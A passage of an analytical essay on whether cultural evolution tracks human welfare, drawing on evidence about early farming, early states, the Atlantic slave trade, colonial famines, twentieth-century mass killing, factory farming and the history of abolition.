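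Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta. Settled people had more viral infections and intestinal worms, and more of their children died. But settled women had more births and more surviving children. *Demography of grandmothering* puts fertility at 7.7 births for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. At those rates, settled mothers would raise more children than mobile ones as long as their children were at least 86% as likely to survive (6.6 ÷ 7.7).

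Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, offer a biological explanation. A body has limited energy for growing, maintaining itself, fighting infection and reproducing. Farming supplied more energy but also exposed people to more disease, so their bodies used more energy for fighting infection and reproducing and less for growing. Women had babies closer together, and the extra births outnumbered any extra deaths. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes the same combination of smaller bodies and growing populations among early farmers in the central Mediterranean.

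The link between farming and higher fertility seen among the Agta does not hold everywhere. In *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024) compared 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Women in societies that anthropologists label as farming did not have more children than women in those labelled as foraging. Individual women who farmed more did tend to have more children, but not in every society.

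Farm work also left the Agta with less free time. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing at four points each day. Adults spent about a third of daylight resting or socialising, but less in camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Agta who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside camp, and foragers about 20. The difference came largely from women, who had half as much leisure in the most agricultural camps as in camps that only foraged.

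This is good evidence about the Agta but uncertain evidence about prehistory. Few Agta own rice fields, so most of their farm work is planting and harvesting for other people. Foraging is also easier for them than it would have been 10,000 years ago, because they trade about half their meat and fish to farmers for rice with roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times the calories. They also face discrimination, which may worsen the health of those who live closest to town. The loss of leisure may not be general. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* compares many societies, though it looks at paid work rather than farming. It finds that men's work rises from about 45 to 55 hours a week as they move into fully commercial labour, while women work nearly 55 hours throughout.

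### How growth can beat welfare

The Agta results suggest how farming could have spread even if it made people's lives worse. Imagine equal numbers of foragers and farmers. The foragers have a welfare of 1.0 each and their numbers stay constant. The farmers have a welfare of only 0.8, but their numbers grow by 0.5% a year. After t years:

farmers per forager = 1.005^t

average welfare = 0.8 × farmers' share + 1.0 × foragers' share

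| Years | Farmers per forager | Farmers' share of people | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 62% | 0.88 |
| 500 | 12 | 92% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 147 | 99.3% | 0.80 |

Farmers in this example take over through population growth alone, without conquering anyone and without any forager taking up farming or thinking it a good idea. They would take over just as quickly if their welfare were 0.5, provided they kept growing at the same rate. So the process does not track welfare, although farming is highly adaptive in Hanson's sense of leaving descendants. Average welfare falls, but the population is 74 times as large after 1,000 years, so total welfare is about 66 times what it was. Someone who cares about the total could call the change an improvement.

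Real farmers can't have kept up this pace for long. At 0.5% a year, one farmer would have nearly 70 billion descendants after 5,000 years. Growth must have come in bursts as farmers reached new land, then stopped as the land filled up. By then there might have been few foragers left nearby, and too many farmers for them all to go back to foraging.

How well the example fits history depends on whether farming spread through farmers' children or through foragers who chose to copy farmers. Stock and colleagues describe cases of both. In central Europe, farming spread mainly with farmers moving up from the Balkans, and in Britain, farmers from the continent seem to have replaced the local foragers. In the eastern Baltic, people adopted pottery about 7,400 years ago but kept hunting and gathering, and did not farm on a large scale for another 3,400 years. Southern crops grew poorly there, so the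 delay looks like a sensible choice. People who could take up crops gradually and keep hunting may have avoided much of the harm, which is consistent with the stable heights in the Levant and China.

Even people who chose farming freely could have misjudged it, because a full granary is easy to see and copy, while worms and stunted growth develop slowly and have no obvious cause. But parents may have wanted large families, in which case farming gave them something they valued along with the extra illness. Cohen and the economist Ester Boserup suggested that people farmed because they had become too numerous to live by foraging. If so, the right comparison is between early farmers and hungry foragers on crowded land, and farming might have been the better of two bad options.

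### Grain, taxes and captives

The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar case against early governments in *Against the Grain* (2017). People in Mesopotamia lived in villages and grew crops for thousands of years before the first states appeared there, so farming did not lead straight to government. Scott thought states also needed a population that depended on grain, because grain is easy to tax. Wheat and barley grow above ground and ripen at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see how much there is, come at harvest, and take a measured share that will keep in a storehouse. But cassava can stay in the ground for a year or more, so a farmer can dig it up after the collector has left.

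In Scott's account, life under such a state was bad enough that many people ran away. Taxes, forced labour and epidemics reduced the population, and rulers replaced the losses with captives from war and slave raids. He suggested that city walls served partly to keep taxpayers in, and that when a state collapsed, many of its subjects may have benefited from scattering. If he is right, early states are a clearer example than early farms of cultural evolution failing to track human interests, since rulers used force to stop people from acting on their own judgement of what was good for them.

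The argument about grain has some support. The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that complex hierarchies developed where people grew cereals, and that the fertility of the land made little difference. But the kingdoms of Hawaii lived on taro and sweet potatoes, and Andean states stored freeze-dried potatoes as well as maize. The argument about flight is harder to check, because the scribes worked for the state and people who escaped seldom left records.

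Others think that early states gave their subjects something in return. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring studied places in southern Iraq where a river had shifted away from the fields, so that farmers needed canals no single household could dig. States were more likely to form in these places, and people there built canals and paid tribute. This is hard to explain by coercion alone, because the land had become less worth taxing. Still, taxes can pay for canals and leave people worse off than they would be somewhere without a king.

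Skeletons provide a partial test of whether states made people safer. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, collected data on the remains of 3,539 people from what are now seven countries. They counted those with weapon wounds or blows to the upper part of the skull, where falls seldom cause injuries. About 9% had such injuries, and the table shows the trend.

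| Period | Approximate dates (BCE) | Politics | Violent injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic | 12,000–4500 | Foraging bands, then farming villages | Low |
| Chalcolithic | 4500–3300 | First towns and weak proto-states | Highest |
| Early and Middle Bronze Age | 3300–1550 | Stronger states, written laws, more trade | Falling |
| Late Bronze and Iron Age | 1550–400 | Drought, collapse, then large empires | Higher again |

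Both Scott and his critics can find support in the evidence on violence. Violence rose as the first proto-states formed, then fell once states had courts and could keep order. Baten and colleagues still found this fall after accounting for drought, population size and new weapons. They do not claim to have shown that states caused it, and the evidence is uneven. Two-thirds of the skeletons come from Turkey, and only 65 date from the Late Bronze Age. Farmers without states were not always peaceful either. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports skull injuries in about 11% of Neolithic skeletons on average across six regions, though some of these injuries may have been accidental.

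Safer lives were also not necessarily freer or richer. Bronze Age rulers seem to have redirected some violence towards foreigners, and soldiers who died on distant campaigns would seldom be buried at home. Inequality grew while injuries declined, as poor farmers fell into debt to merchants. Later, the Assyrian empire deported people on a massive scale. Debt and deportation don't usually cause skull fractures, so skeletons don't show much of what Scott objected to.

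### Do later gains redeem the losses?

If farming did harm people, the harm took thousands of years to wear off. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by gradual recovery over 6,000 years (about 240 generations). Marciniak and colleagues find a similar pattern. Relative to the height their genes predicted, people were about 2 centimetres taller in the Copper Age than in the Neolithic, 2.7 centimetres taller in the Bronze Age and 3.3 centimetres taller in the Iron Age. The Iron Age gain made up for most of the height the first farmers had lost.

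Lifespans may have recovered even more slowly. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan put life expectancy at birth among recent foraging peoples at 21 to 37 years. In England in 1700, after nearly 6,000 years of farming in Britain, it was 37. Modern foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones, but farming may have added little to life expectancy until shortly before the modern gains began.

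Part of the recovery came from genes rather than better customs. Cox, Mathieson and colleagues found that the gene for digesting milk made ancient people taller by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 1.5 centimetres, although it has no such effect today. Dairying was a cultural invention, and people could make yogurt and cheese without the gene. But the gene became common because people who lacked it left fewer descendants, possibly because more of them died in famines and epidemics. If so, dairy herders' descendants were better fed partly because of those deaths.

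Farming probably made today's long life expectancy possible, because foraging bands could not have supported universities or vaccine factories. That is a good reason to be glad that farming spread, even though it left the farmers of 5000 BCE stunted. But it doesn't show that culture was tracking human interests at the time. Early farmers weren't planting barley to make modern medicine possible, and barley would have spread just as far if science had never followed.

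Sauer's theory is compatible with a long decline, since he claims only a slight bias towards improvement. But the delay also matters because so many people lived and died during it. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and by its figures roughly three-quarters of them were born after farming began and before industrialisation. Most of the people whose lives farming made worse died long before its benefits arrived.

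## Which moral catastrophes grew alongside modern progress?

Unlike the harm from early farming, some great harms grew during the same centuries as the modern gains, and often in the same countries. Slave ships carried more people in the late eighteenth century than ever before, tens of millions starved under colonial and communist governments, and farms now kill more animals each year than ever.

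### Slavery during the Enlightenment

Slave traders shipped Africans to the Americas from the early sixteenth century until 1866. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database that historians built from shipping records, puts the total at 12.5 million people. More than four-fifths of them left Africa after 1700.

| Period | Captives who left Africa | On British ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1501–1550 | 64,000 | 0 |
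| 1551–1600 | 213,000 | 2,000 |
| 1601–1650 | 668,000 | 34,000 |
| 1651–1700 | 1.21 million | 395,000 |
| 1701–1750 | 2.56 million | 965,000 |
| 1751–1800 | 3.93 million | 1.58 million |
| 1801–1850 | 3.65 million | 284,000 |
| 1851–1866 | 226,000 | 0 |

These figures are more reliable than most numbers from the period, because SlaveVoyages has records of 36,000 of an estimated 41,000 voyages. Population growth doesn't explain the increase, since the trade more than tripled between the late seventeenth and late eighteenth centuries while the world's population less than doubled. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017) report that four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European before 1820.

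Britain carried about 40% of the captives in the Atlantic slave trade in the second half of the eighteenth century, more than any other country, although its Parliament and press were among the freest in Europe. Freer trade made the slave trade larger. After Parliament ended the Royal African Company's monopoly in 1698, independent merchants expanded it, using credit and insurance to spread their risks. Slave traders dealt in people as goods and could still make a profit when about one captive in seven died at sea, which complicates Pinker's claim that commerce makes other people more valuable alive.

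The slave trade also continued after the first bans. Britain outlawed its own trade in 1807, but Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried 1.3 million enslaved people between 1826 and 1850, more than in any earlier quarter-century.

### Famine under colonial rule

European empires expanded rapidly in the late nineteenth century, while many European workers were winning the vote. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists 1.3 million deaths from forced labour and displacement in the Congo Free State between 1899 and 1905, and about 80,000 in the German genocide of the Herero and Nama, in what is now Namibia. The largest tolls were in British India, where about 6.1 million people died in the famine of 1876–78, 5.5 million in 1896–97 and 3 million in Bengal during the Second World War.

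In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Sullivan and Hickel estimate that India had between 50 and 165 million excess deaths from 1881 to 1920, and they blame colonial policy. The range is so wide because nobody knows what death rate would have been normal:

excess deaths = population × years × (actual death rate − normal death rate)

India had roughly 290 million people over those 40 years, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by 1 per 1,000 people a year adds about 11.6 million excess deaths. A difference of 10 per 1,000 accounts for the whole range. The total also includes deaths from the 1918 influenza epidemic, which killed people in every kind of country. The fall in Indian life expectancy is less disputable than the total. Sullivan and Hickel's *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years* reports that life expectancy fell from 26.7 years in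 the 1880s to 21.9 in the 1910s.

In *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016), the economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks colonialism explains the famines poorly. Drought set off the worst ones, and they became rare after about 1900, while Britain still ruled India. In *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), he credits the decline to railways, relief codes, epidemic control and better information about crops and weather. He argues that officials in the 1870s often lacked the money and knowledge to help.

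Sullivan and Hickel answer that the government had enough capacity to export record amounts of grain during the famines. They add that in 1876 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, threatened to imprison people who gave food to the poor.

Roy wants a single cause to explain why famines happened and why they stopped. This is too strict, since a government can kill people with one policy and later adopt a better one. But he is right that drought mattered. China, which no European power ruled, lost about 9.4 million people to famine in 1876–79. Drought and weak government would probably have killed many Indians under any ruler, and British policy made the toll worse. Railways carried grain to the ports for export and later to hungry districts.

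### Mass killing in the twentieth century

Germany in 1933 had some of the world's best universities, almost universal literacy and long-established social insurance. Over the next twelve years, its government and its allies murdered six million Jews. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, they also killed about 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles and at least 250,000 people with disabilities. Doctors helped choose the disabled victims on the basis of eugenics, which many scientists then respected.

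In the Soviet Union, Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain. About six million people starved between 1931 and 1933, half of them in Ukraine. Historians dispute whether the Ukrainian famine was genocide. Stalin's police also shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly, caused the deadliest famine on record. The World Peace Foundation puts the toll at 36 million deaths between 1958 and 1962, though other estimates range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the state took a share of the grain based on those inflated figures.

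Both governments taught millions of people to read and greatly extended medical care. Sullivan and Hickel cite one reconstruction in which China's average death rate in 1959–61 was lower than British India's from 1921 to 1950. The comparison shows how a list of catastrophes can miss chronic harm, though it doesn't make the Chinese famine less terrible.

Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) points out that famine almost disappeared from most of the world during the twentieth century, which also had some of the worst famines in history. It cites the economist Amartya Sen's explanation that elected governments have to answer to hungry voters and a free press. Stalin and Mao had modern means of collecting grain, but no newspaper or opposition party could force them to stop.

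### Factory farming

Vitamin supplements and antibiotics allowed twentieth-century farmers to keep thousands of chickens indoors, and selective breeding made the birds grow faster. In 2024, farmers and slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food, nearly 11 for every person, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. The number rose by 1.85% that year, about twice as fast as the human population.

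An estimated 74% of the world's land livestock live on factory farms, as do 99% of farmed animals in the United States. The global figure is very uncertain (Our World in Data, *How many animals are factory-farmed?*, 2023). "Factory farm" has no agreed definition, and the American standard is based on the number of animals and days of confinement, not the space each animal has. Fish farming has grown even faster. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 124 billion farmed fish (range 78 to 171 billion) were killed in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990.

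If animals matter morally even a little, these numbers count heavily against moral progress. Laws and attitudes have become kinder to animals in many countries, but far more animals now live in close confinement.

Factory farming cannot by itself refute the claim that cultural evolution tracks human interests, because a culture could serve people very well while treating animals terribly. The average person ate 2.9 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 17 kilograms in 2022, according to Sentient Media. Many people wanted more meat, intensive farming made it cheap, and the farms would presumably have spread less if people had disliked the product. This is what we would expect if cultural evolution tracked human interests.

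Harm to people would be relevant evidence, however. World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025), a press release from a campaign group, claims that factory farming shortens human lives. Heavy use of antibiotics on farms helps resistant bacteria spread, and crowded birds can pass new strains of influenza to people. Cheap meat may also not be what people would want if they knew more about it. For example, someone who buys cheap chicken might stop after visiting the farm.

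The slave trade counts against both moral progress and the claim that cultural evolution tracks human interests, because its victims were people. The trade served the interests of planters, merchants and sugar buyers but not those of millions of slaves, so cultural evolution tracked human interests only in part.

### Survivals, accidents or products of modern life?

Old motives explain only part of why these harms accompanied progress. Slavery, conquest and hatred of Jews are all ancient. But if the harms were just leftovers from an older order, they should have been worst where modern institutions were weakest, and should have shrunk as those institutions spread. Instead, the slave trade grew most in a leading commercial country, and factory farming had no ancient counterpart.

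Accidents explain particular disasters better than they explain harms that continued for decades or centuries. Hitler might never have become chancellor without the Depression, and British officials' beliefs didn't cause the monsoon to fail in 1876. But bad luck can't explain a slave trade that sent out 41,000 ships over three and a half centuries, or the slaughter of land animals, which has risen continuously for 60 years, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

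Modern finance, technology and organisation best explain the scale of these catastrophes. Credit and insurance paid for slave voyages, and telegraphs and railways helped merchants sell Indian grain abroad during famines. Censuses and card files helped officials find Jews, mass parties mobilised people against class enemies, and scientists bred faster-growing chickens. But the same capacities produced vaccines and famine relief, so they don't explain as well why people caused the catastrophes.

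In all these cases the victims had little power over those who harmed them. Slaves had no legal rights, Indians could not vote out the viceroy, and chickens cannot protest. This fits Cofnas's view that moral norms tend to protect people who can press their interests. But weakness alone doesn't explain mass murder, since powerful people usually exploit or ignore the weak without trying to exterminate them.

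### Bauman and the Holocaust

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argues that modern civilisation was a necessary but not sufficient condition for the Holocaust. He rejects the idea that the Holocaust was barbarism breaking through a thin layer of civilisation. In his account, modern governments came to see society as a garden, with a design to carry out and weeds to remove. Bureaucracy divided the removal into routine tasks, so many ordinary people could contribute without thinking much about the result.

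Bauman supports this by tracing the "twisted road" to the death camps. Hitler wanted Germany rid of Jews but, on this account, did not specify how. Officials first tried forced emigration, then a reserve in occupied Poland, then a plan to ship Jews to Madagascar. Each plan failed or became too small as Germany conquered more territory, and officials settled on extermination as the most practical solution. They also kept making rules unprompted, and in 1942, with mass murder under way, they were still banning German Jews from keeping pets.

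In his 1997 review essay *Modernity and the Holocaust*, which shares its title with Bauman's book, the historian A. Dirk Moses objects that Bauman's argument explains the means but not the will to kill. Bureaucratic routine doesn't explain why Nazis regarded Jewish villagers in eastern Europe as deadly enemies of Germany. Moses also asks why industrial killing did not continue in other fully modern countries, and points out that the genocide in Rwanda did not seem to come from a specifically modern sickness. Krupa (2012), in *Auschwitz i nowoczesność*, reports that other critics, including the historian Yehuda Bauer, also stressed ideology and the irrational side of Nazism.

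Bauman's theory also fits some of the Holocaust's killings better than others. About 2.7 million Jews died in killing centres, but Germans and their collaborators murdered about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres, in more than 1,500 places. Many of the killers stood within sight of their victims, so an office worker's distance from the killing can't explain what they did. Still, the shootings needed organised police units and lists of residents. Even in Rwanda, where many killers used machetes, radio broadcasters urged them on and they used identity cards to help pick out Tutsi.

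Bauman argues convincingly that the Holocaust needed a modern state and that nothing in efficiency or expertise forbids murder. His claim that bureaucratic culture made genocide more likely is much harder to show, because many states had efficient bureaucracies and very few built death camps.

### Is there a catastrophe now that most people don't recognise?

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, thinks his own society is probably responsible for a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, closer to death or slavery than to insult, that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility.

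Williams argues inductively that almost every past society had terrible moral blind spots, so ours probably does too. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

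The argument depends on how we judge the past. On Schwitzgebel's random-walk model, people in every age would find such blind spots in their ancestors. Williams avoids this problem by assuming that there are moral facts. Another solution is to count only harms that the victims opposed. Slaves revolted and starving peasants hid grain, so the induction still has plenty of evidence.

But on that version, the victims of most past catastrophes knew about them, and more powerful people ignored or silenced those victims. A society where all adults can vote and publish complaints may therefore have fewer undiscovered human victims than Rome did. This is less reassuring about prisoners, foreigners and young children, and not reassuring at all about animals.

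Williams's disjunctive argument starts from the many issues a society might be wrong about, such as abortion, prisons, world poverty, animals and its duties to future generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic, and the questions are independent. The chance that none is catastrophic is 0.95^15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe.

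The result changes greatly with the assumptions, as the table shows for 15 practices.

| How the possible mistakes are related | Chance of at least one, at 5% each | Chance of at least one, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| All occur together or not at all | 5% | 1% |
| Independent | 54% | 14% |
| No two can occur together | 75% | 15% |

Williams thinks his example is conservative, because some mistakes exclude each other. For example, a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But other mistakes probably go together. Someone who is wrong to dismiss the suffering of pigs is likely to be wrong about chickens too, so listing them separately would exaggerate the risk. The length of the list is also partly a choice, and some items fit his definition only loosely. He includes the possibility that American culture wrongly pressures about a million women a year into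 raising children from accidental pregnancies. That could be a serious wrong, but it is far from obvious that it compares to slavery.

The argument is more persuasive when the numbers are very large. Williams notes that Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If killing a pig were a hundredth as bad as killing a person, that would be as bad as a million human deaths. At one ten-thousandth, the world's 87.9 billion land animals would be equivalent to nearly nine million human deaths. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects that by 2033 people will be slaughtering about 4 trillion more farmed insects a year than in 2023. Even a one-in-a-million chance that an insect matters as much as a person would then imply an enormous expected harm. But these results depend almost entirely on how much weight an animal's death gets relative to a person's, and nobody knows how to choose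 that weight.

Since nobody can stop a catastrophe they haven't identified, Williams recommends faster research, especially in ethics, and institutions that can change course quickly. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to prevent civil war. It would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it.

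## Was the abolition of slavery bound to happen?

In the 1780s slavery was legal in most of the world, and slave ships were carrying more people across the Atlantic than ever before. No country permits slavery today. If general forces such as industrial growth or widening sympathy made abolition almost certain, they may bring other moral gains too. There is much less reason to expect such gains if abolition depended on a few campaigners and a lucky turn in politics.

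### Was slavery already failing?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's West Indian colonies became less profitable after American independence, while British opinion turned towards free markets. On this view, Parliament abolished slavery once British capitalists no longer needed it.

Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), report that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06 and British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. Both shares were rising. In the 35 years after the ban, Britain's West Indian sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in rival slave economies more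 than tripled. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, but that his claim about free-market ideology lasted longer.

Later historians looked for subtler links between capitalism and abolition. David Brion Davis thought that industrialists condemned slavery partly because they were comfortable with wage labour. Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance trade taught people to trace the remote effects of their actions, including those on slaves. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, replies that French and Catalan businessmen sided with slavery, and that British slave traders were among the most sophisticated merchants of their time, yet none joined the abolitionists. He adds that sympathy alone could have led people to ask for better conditions on the ships, but the abolitionists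 demanded an end to the trade. The politician Charles James Fox compared mere regulation to "regulation of robbery and restriction of murder".

Stamatov's examples show that commerce was not enough to turn people against slavery, but not that it was irrelevant. The movement began in the first country to industrialise, which would be a large coincidence if commerce had played no part.

### How the British campaign began

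Many people thought slavery wrong long before anyone organised against it. Late Roman and medieval lawyers called it contrary to nature, and European thinkers discussed natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans. This is a problem for Singer's view that reasoning leads people to widen their concern, since these ideas were available for so long and so few people concluded from them that slavery should end.

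In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why some people began to act against slavery. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he compares earlier generations to New Yorkers like himself, who walk past homeless people, feel that something should be done, and continue on their way to work.

The Quakers were the first community to turn disapproval of slavery into a rule. They had no priests who could silence a dissenter, and from the late seventeenth century a minority argued that slaveholding conflicted with their pacifism and simplicity. In the 1760s and 1770s, when many Quakers feared that their community had grown lax, the reformers made giving up slaves a condition of membership. Pennsylvania's small slave population helped, because Quakers there could reject slavery without overturning their society. In Barbados, where society depended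 on sugar and slaves, Quaker critics of slavery made no progress.

At first this rule applied only to Quakers. When American Quakers asked London Quakers to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, they refused because they did not want to attract attention. In Brown's account, the American Revolution changed the politics of slavery. Colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, and Anthony Benezet, a Quaker pamphleteer in Philadelphia, asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers mocked the colonists as slaveholders who talked of liberty, and colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but once people blamed their opponents for slavery, they could win credit by opposing it. After Britain lost the war, some of its elite wondered what was wrong with the empire and became more willing to question the slave trade.

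A committee in London began a national campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican, made it his life's work. In 1791–92 the campaigners presented 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, nearly a fifth of the number of adult men in Britain. The French Revolution then frightened conservatives into resisting reform of any kind. Parliament banned the trade only in 1807, under a coalition that lasted about a year and agreed on little else. It passed emancipation in 1833, after an electoral reform gave the vote to many more Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the movement. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Dissenters made up about 21% of the new electorate.

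Brown thinks that the movement was very unlikely to start, but that some kind of success became far more likely once it existed, because campaigners could keep trying until Parliament was favourable. If so, the lucky coalition of 1806–07 explains the date of abolition better than why abolition happened at all.

### Revolt in Saint-Domingue

In 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose against their owners. French officials there needed soldiers to fight Spain and Britain, and in 1793 they declared the slaves free, fourteen years before Britain banned even the slave trade. The government in Paris extended the decree to its other colonies in 1794. Napoleon restored slavery elsewhere in 1802, but his army failed to reconquer Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804.

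The revolt had mixed effects elsewhere. Brown argues that it led the French to associate abolition with violence, and planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded to supply the sugar that Haiti no longer produced. But a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies, and they voted for emancipation in 1833.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives revolt a small role in abolition. He argues that slaves had resisted throughout history, so resistance can't explain why slavery ended when it did. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that this leaves out Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, as well as Abraham Lincoln and the payments to slave owners for freeing their slaves. MacAskill's argument works for resistance in general but not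 for Saint-Domingue, because a slave revolt that permanently ended slavery in a whole country was as new as a mass petition against the slave trade. It also took a civil war to free most of the slaves in the United States.

### What abolition cost Britain

If Britain gave up the slave trade at great expense, self-interest does not explain the decision well. Kaufmann and Pape call its campaign to suppress the trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Norway, the most generous aid donor of the late twentieth century, gave about 1%. West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of Britain's national income in 1805–06, shortly before the campaign began.

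| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

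These items add up to 1.95%. The published total is lower by exactly the amount for exports to West Africa, perhaps because the estimate for the slave trade already includes those goods.

The government spent only about 0.14% of national income a year on compensation and suppression. The rest of the estimate comes from comparing what happened with what Britain would have earned and paid if it had kept trading and using slaves. The loss would be smaller if merchants found other profitable uses for their ships and money.

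People may also not have noticed profits they never made. Brown thinks opposing slavery was almost costless for most Britons, since its effects were overseas. Kaufmann and Pape reply that many supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Parliament's £20 million in compensation to slave owners was projected to require a 4% tax rise for ten years. Tariffs that protected sugar grown by free workers cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. But Parliament then voted to equalise the duties on free-grown sugar and slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, so there was a limit to what Britons would pay.

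Others question Britain's motives. French and American critics at the time suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. An essay in Boston Review argues that Britain acted from both idealism and material interest, since its planters were by then short of workers while their rivals still imported slaves, and its naval crews earned prize money for captured ships. Kaufmann and Pape argue, however, that by the late 1830s hardly anyone in Britain except the planters would have gained from cutting off the rivals' supply of slaves, and the planters had lost their political influence.

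Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes new evidence from the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. They found that ideology was the main factor in how members of Parliament voted on ending the patrols, which supports a moral motive. They also found that the patrols reduced the slave trade only modestly, even when they occupied more than 14% of the fleet. Brazil's 1850 law reduced the trade much more, though British pressure helped bring about that law.

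Concern for slaves was only part of the moral motive. Many campaigners also believed that God would punish Britain for its sins, and they saw planters, aristocrats and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that people will almost never make such large sacrifices purely for the good of foreigners, and are more likely to make them as part of a programme to reform their own society.

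### Could slavery have lasted?

MacAskill argues that without this movement slavery might still be legal and widespread today. Slavery was profitable, and machines were slow to replace slave labor. In the American South, machines took over the cotton harvest only after the Second World War. People can also live with inconsistent moral views for centuries. Even with British pressure, abolition took more than a hundred years to reach the rest of the world. Ethiopia abolished slavery in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980.

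His argument also relies on a lasting campaign against slavery itself having arisen only once. As 80,000 Hours puts it, if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements in history, so that one could succeed if another failed. Earlier efforts mostly protected particular groups. Muslim reformers in West Africa, for instance, tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians. Several Chinese rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery in general, but it returned under later dynasties. Even having been a slave did not always turn people against slavery. Brown mentions princes from what is now Nigeria who were slave traders until captors shipped them to the Americas. They eventually got home and went back to selling slaves.

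This is good evidence that abolition was improbable for most of history. It is much weaker evidence that abolition was improbable in the nineteenth century, because Britain spread abolition before other countries had much time to develop their own movements. From 1817 it used threats, cash payments and persuasion to get Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands to sign treaties against the slave trade. It later seized Portuguese and Brazilian ships, and its navy exchanged shots with a Brazilian fort. Campaigners abroad also copied British methods. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded France's abolitionist society after meeting Clarkson in London.

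The later abolitions are therefore not independent trials, so they can't show that every modern society would have ended slavery. For the same reason, the absence of a second independent movement can't show that none would have appeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five countries each had a 10% chance per decade of starting a lasting movement. The chance that at least one movement would start within a century is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If each country's chance were 0.2% per decade, the chance of at least one movement would be about 10%. In either case, if the first movement spread quickly to the other countries, historians would find only one independent movement.

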